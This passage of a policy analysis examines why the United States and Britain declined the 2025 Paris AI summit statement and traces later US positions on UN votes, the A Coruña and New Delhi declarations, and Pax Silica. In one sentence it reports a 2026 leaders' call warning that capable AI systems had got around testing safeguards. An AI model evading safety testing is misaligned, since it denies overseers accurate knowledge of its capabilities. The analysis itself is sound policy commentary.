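The remaining explanation is that the president had changed. The timing supports this, since the United States had endorsed statements at both previous summits and refused at the first one after Trump's return. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that Vance's speech was "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration. The new officials also had only three weeks to deal with a text whose drafting had probably begun before they took office.

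But the change of president explains the timing of the policy shift better than the reasons for it. Trump was also president in 2019 and 2020, when the United States endorsed the OECD principles and joined the Global Partnership on AI. Something else must account for the difference between his two terms, such as the new hostility to diversity policies or a harder line on international institutions. A Democratic administration might not have liked the Paris text either, since it dropped much of the safety agenda that Biden's officials had supported.

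### Britain's separate reasons

The United Kingdom also refused to sign, but it gave its reasons. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesman said that Britain agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, according to the Times report on Storyfa, so it evidently did not object to sustainability itself.

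The British government said it wanted clearer provisions on global governance, while the Americans reportedly wanted fewer references to international bodies. When reporters asked whether the two countries' decisions were linked, the spokesman replied that Britain's "is not about the U.S." and that he "wasn't aware" of Washington's reasons, according to SiliconANGLE's *US, UK refuse to sign agreement on ‘safe’ and ‘inclusive’ AI* (2025).

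Not everyone believed Britain's stated reasons for not signing. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* quoted the philosopher John Tasioulas, who attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States. One person close to the British government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with a complaint that it was not specific enough. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it was difficult to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with.

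The security complaint is at least consistent with British policy. Britain had started the summits to deal with the dangers of frontier AI, and days after Paris it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A footnote in the draft circulated to EU governments limited the statement to civilian uses of AI, but that does not explain Britain's refusal, because the footnote described the limit as the practice at earlier summits, whose statements Britain had endorsed. The difference was that the Paris text contained little about misuse and loss of control. Britain is also unlikely to have been trying only to please Washington, because that same week Technology Secretary Peter Kyle promised to keep Britain's online safety rules and to proceed with mandatory testing of AI models, including American ones.

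### Reactions to the summit

Supporters of lighter regulation were delighted with Vance. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised his "full-throated rejection" of European-style, precautionary regulation. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called his address the most forceful speech on AI's opportunities she had heard in more than a decade of listening to heads of state on the subject.

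Macron replied in his closing speech that he too wanted less red tape, but that people would reject AI if they could not trust it. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a specialist at the French research institute Ifri, called the missing signatures "a slap in the face for French diplomacy", because France had wanted an alliance of democracies behind the text. According to Heise's *AI summit in Paris*, the hosts then tried to play down the statement's importance.

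Other critics blamed the countries that had refused to sign, because they thought an imperfect common position was better than none. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported strong criticism of the US and British governments. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that Britain had damaged its own standing.

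People worried about catastrophic risks often took the opposite view. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because it considered the text vague and unambitious. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer before the summit that the draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes". He thought signing would not be in the new administration's interests and that Britain should consider refusing too. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

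These critics agreed with Vance that the statement did not deserve a signature, but on little else. The Future of Life Institute saw refusal as a way to ask for stronger commitments, while Vance wanted governments to spend less time on safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh saw some room for compromise. In the RUSI commentary, he argued that future talks should concentrate on the security risks of the most advanced models and leave diversity and broader social questions to other forums. He thought Washington might accept that more readily because it would not require burdensome rules across the whole economy.

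Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and working instead through existing bodies and the planned UN panel. By then the French presidency had already announced that India would host the next summit.

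## Did the United States reject all international AI declarations after Paris?

The United States did not join most of the broad international texts on AI that followed the Paris statement. But a year after Paris it endorsed one in New Delhi, as did China, and it also wrote new ones of its own. These choices help test the five explanations of the Paris refusal.

### The policy after Paris

In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* set out the administration's policy on international bodies under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It objected that too many efforts by bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 called for "burdensome regulations", promoted "cultural agendas" through vague "codes of conduct", or had been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

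That sentence supports three of the explanations: dislike of regulation, dislike of the wording, and rivalry with China. It also covers bodies whose texts the United States had helped to write, including the OECD principles and the G7's Hiroshima code. Yet the White House told diplomats to work within these bodies rather than leave them, using America's position to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that favor innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

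Kratsios took a harder line at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. He said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. In the UN transcript of the debate, he also called "social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk" ideological fixations that endangered progress. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* contrasts the speech with the action plan and concludes that Kratsios wanted to minimize the role of international bodies rather than lead in them to counter China.

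The administration was not entirely consistent. A day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the White House would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty, and that he hoped the UN could play "a constructive role".

### The earlier endorsements

The United States does not appear to have formally withdrawn any endorsement it made between 2019 and 2024, although the evidence is indirect. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reported that the American AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was still convening the international network of such institutes. Companies also continued to report under the Hiroshima code. Palayer, Bruun and Vincent Boulanin wrote in the yearbook's 2026 edition that in June 2025 the UN secretary-general listed the Political Declaration on military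 AI among current initiatives and described it as American-led.

A government can also leave its name on a non-binding text but stop working on it, which attracts far less attention than withdrawing. The clearest reversals came at the UN, where similar resolutions come up year after year and each government has to vote again.

### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the United States voted against all three General Assembly resolutions about military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

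The broadest resolution, on AI in the military domain, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in opposing it. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The 2024 version asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, while the new one arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva.

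The United States' *Explanation of vote* said the resolution risked creating "a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology and over American soldiers. It called any attempt to settle the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". This was severe language for three days of talks, but the United States was objecting to where the talks might lead. Parker and Kratsios had expressed a milder version of this worry about the Global Partnership on AI.

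The resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Here too, the United States voted against a resolution whose 2024 version it had supported. The 2024 version ordered two days of consultations in New York, while the 2025 text only encouraged further exchanges, so the United States opposed the version that created less new UN activity. But the 2025 text also called for work in Geneva "with a view to future negotiations", which may have contributed to US opposition. Palayer and Bruun attribute the American switch partly to the change of administration.

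The third resolution, which was new, demanded human control over the command and communication systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, even though all three had committed in 2022 to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers evidently had their own reasons to resist a General Assembly demand about their arsenals, so this vote is weak evidence of Trump's AI policy.

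In the same explanation of vote, American diplomats said they had joined the consensus on a cybersecurity resolution, although they were "deeply disappointed" that the report behind it mentioned gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. They disassociated the United States from five paragraphs of that report. They voted no on military AI, although they did not complain about any such wording there. Objectionable wording alone therefore did not determine whether the administration accepted a UN text.

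In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 members of the scientific panel that the Paris statement had promised to set up. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026). The panel's reports are meant to inform governments rather than prescribe policy, and two of its members are American. Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, nonetheless objected to how the members were chosen and said that by creating the panel the UN had gone well beyond its proper role, which she described as "a significant overreach". Six months earlier, the Assembly had adopted the panel's terms of reference without the United States or any other country forcing a vote.

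Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told NBC News that it was "a misrepresentation" to say that the UN was getting into regulation, which he said remained with national governments.

### Refusals outside the United Nations

In an October 2025 speech, *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, American diplomats called efforts to control AI through the UN "or other global bodies" counterproductive. A few days later, while explaining their vote, they said they welcomed talks on military AI "outside the UN". The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was an opportunity for such talks.

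Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending the summit signed its 20 principles, and that neither the United States nor China was among them. The non-binding principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encouraged clear chains of command, and called on governments to share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". Much of this resembles the Political Declaration, which the United States had written. The United States had also endorsed the previous summit's "blueprint for action" in 2024.

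Dawn reports no explanation from the United States for its refusal to sign. An adviser to the process said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before. Several delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign, which would help explain why so many others also did not sign.

In September 2026 a group that included the leaders of Finland and Norway went much further. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warned of capable AI systems that had got around testing safeguards. The group's proposals included mandatory safety tests, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*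 (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported the call. The United States and China were not among the supporters, as *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (The Hague Insider, 2026) noted.

### New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the successor to the Paris summit, took place in the same month as the A Coruña summit and the vote on the UN panel. Kratsios led the American delegation and told the other governments that AI governance "must be local". He criticized the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance for its "general atmosphere of fear" and warned against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

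The United States then endorsed the summit's declaration, which is almost entirely symbolic. By late February, 91 countries and organizations had endorsed it, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). They included China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, as well as Britain, which had also refused to sign in Paris. The White House did not mention the endorsement in its summary of the summit, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

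Comparing the statement from the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris with the declaration from the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi shows what had changed.

- *UN bodies.* The Paris signatories cited General Assembly resolutions, the Global Digital Compact and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and they promised to start the UN dialogue and panel. The New Delhi declaration never mentions the United Nations. Its endorsers referred only to "existing international and other initiatives" and promised to respect national sovereignty.
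- *Inclusion.* The words "inclusive", "diversity" and "gender" are all missing from the New Delhi text. The idea of wider access is still there, in phrases such as "democratizing AI resources" and "uplift all sections of society".
- *Sustainability.* The New Delhi text doesn't contain the word "sustainable" either. It acknowledges AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources but proposes "resilient" and "efficient" systems in response.
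- *Safety.* The short Paris paragraph praising the Bletchley and Seoul summits has no counterpart. The New Delhi endorsers wrote of "secure" and "trustworthy" AI and of measures led by industry, and they avoided the word "safety" altogether.
- *Voluntariness.* "Voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration and once in the Paris statement. The New Delhi endorsers mostly "take note" of the summit's new platforms and guidelines, which commits them to very little.

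The New Delhi declaration also has no equivalent of the Paris warning about market concentration. The two texts have similar aims on energy use and access to AI, which suggests that the administration could accept those aims if they were worded differently.

But the comparison cannot show which change won American support, because the Indian hosts removed references to the UN, the disputed vocabulary and the safety language all at once. It is also unclear whether American negotiators asked for any of these changes. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft circulated to EU governments on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text, so any bargaining over these points had happened earlier.

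The United States also had other business in New Delhi. Kratsios announced new financing for countries that buy American AI, a program to include those countries' leading AI companies in American export packages, and a corps of technical volunteers within the Peace Corps. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that the United States and India also signed a bilateral "AI Opportunity Partnership" there. Refusing India's declaration at the same event would have been awkward, and endorsing it had almost no downside.

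Brookings interpreted the endorsement as a sign that Washington might support voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. That interpretation fits New Delhi but is harder to reconcile with A Coruña, where the principles were also voluntary.

### Pax Silica

The United States also promoted its own declarations through Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. At the group's second summit, in Washington in June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction," he said, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The State Department said more than 20 countries supported the declaration. Boston Global Forum called the signing of an earlier text, the Pax Silica Declaration, a milestone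 of the New Delhi summit.

In June 2025, four months after Paris, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity. The G7 works by consensus, so the United States must have been willing to accept this statement too. The administration evidently did not object to joint statements as such, at least in small groups where it could shape the text.

### Which explanations survive

The main cases after Paris compare as follows.

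| Text | Led by | Role for the UN | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Netherlands, South Korea | Yes | Neither opposed nor abstained | Opposed |
| Resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Austria | Yes | Abstained | Opposed |
| Resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | UN members | Yes | Did not oppose | Opposed |
| A Coruña principles, February 2026 | Spain as host | Summit held outside the UN | Did not sign | Did not sign |
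| UN scientific panel, February 2026 | UN secretary-general | Yes | Supported | Opposed |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | India | No | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity, June 2026 | United States | No | Not a supporter | Led |
| Call for control of frontier AI, September 2026 | Finland, Norway and others | Possibly, through a new institution | Absent | Absent |

Opposition to multilateral governance, especially through the UN, best explains which declarations the United States rejected. It supported none of the texts that gave the UN a role, and its diplomats openly and repeatedly gave this reason. The United States did support the declaration at New Delhi, so it was not simply avoiding large gatherings. However, its opposition to a UN role does not explain why it didn't support the declaration at A Coruña.

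Dislike of regulation may help explain why the United States refused the A Coruña principles but endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The principles asked governments for fairly specific oversight measures, such as sharing information, while the declaration asked for almost nothing. The administration may have disliked even voluntary commitments that could become rules. This is only an inference from one refusal, for which Dawn reported no American explanation.

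Wording is still a partial explanation for the US decisions. The New Delhi declaration contained none of the terms that had reportedly caused trouble in Paris, and the action plan's complaint about "cultural agendas" suggests that the objection to such language was sincere. However, the cybersecurity resolution shows that this objection did not always determine the US position.

The United States signed alongside China in New Delhi, so reluctance to sign with Beijing explains very little. Rivalry with China matters more as a source of distrust. Lovelace said Washington would not cede authority to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes", which links the objection to China with the objection to the UN.

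The change of president explains the reversed US votes on military AI and autonomous weapons better than the changes in those texts do. But it cannot explain why the same administration refused the declaration in Paris and accepted the one in New Delhi.

Eight cases cannot settle the matter, especially since they are not independent. The same diplomats considered the three December resolutions on the same day, under the same instructions. The United States' absence from the list for the September call doesn't prove that it was invited and declined. Most of the texts also differed in several ways at once, including who hosted. The administration's policy may also have hardened after February 2025, so its later reasons may differ from those it had in Paris.

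### Does refusal leave the rules to China?

Critics of the American position argue that the UN's work will continue anyway, with more Chinese influence. At the Security Council, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke just before Kratsios and supported a central role for the UN in governing AI. He also promised developing countries 200 training programs on the digital economy and AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China and Zambia lead a group of eighty countries and UN entities that holds seminars on building AI capacity and sponsored a resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 2024.

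The possible harms are commercial as well as diplomatic. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that as Beijing's regulatory standards spread, Chinese companies will export their models more easily and American companies will face higher costs. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action* welcomes the US action plan's aim of countering China in international bodies but doubts that a State Department facing deep staff cuts can achieve it.

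The administration replied that a country gains influence by supplying the technology. In New Delhi, Kratsios offered governments American systems that they could own and run within their borders, and help paying for them. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told the Pax Silica summit that "no state-directed rival can keep pace" with America's private sector and its partners. He called it a "myth" that global governance of AI was developing in the UN or in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed.

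Landau had a point about formal power, since neither a General Assembly resolution nor a report from the scientific panel can bind anyone. American chips and models may also matter more to a developing country than a seminar in Beijing. But a government that buys American systems can still base its regulations on China's, and American companies would then have to follow them. Exports do not address that part of the criticism, and the action plan itself called for American diplomats to argue their case inside these bodies.
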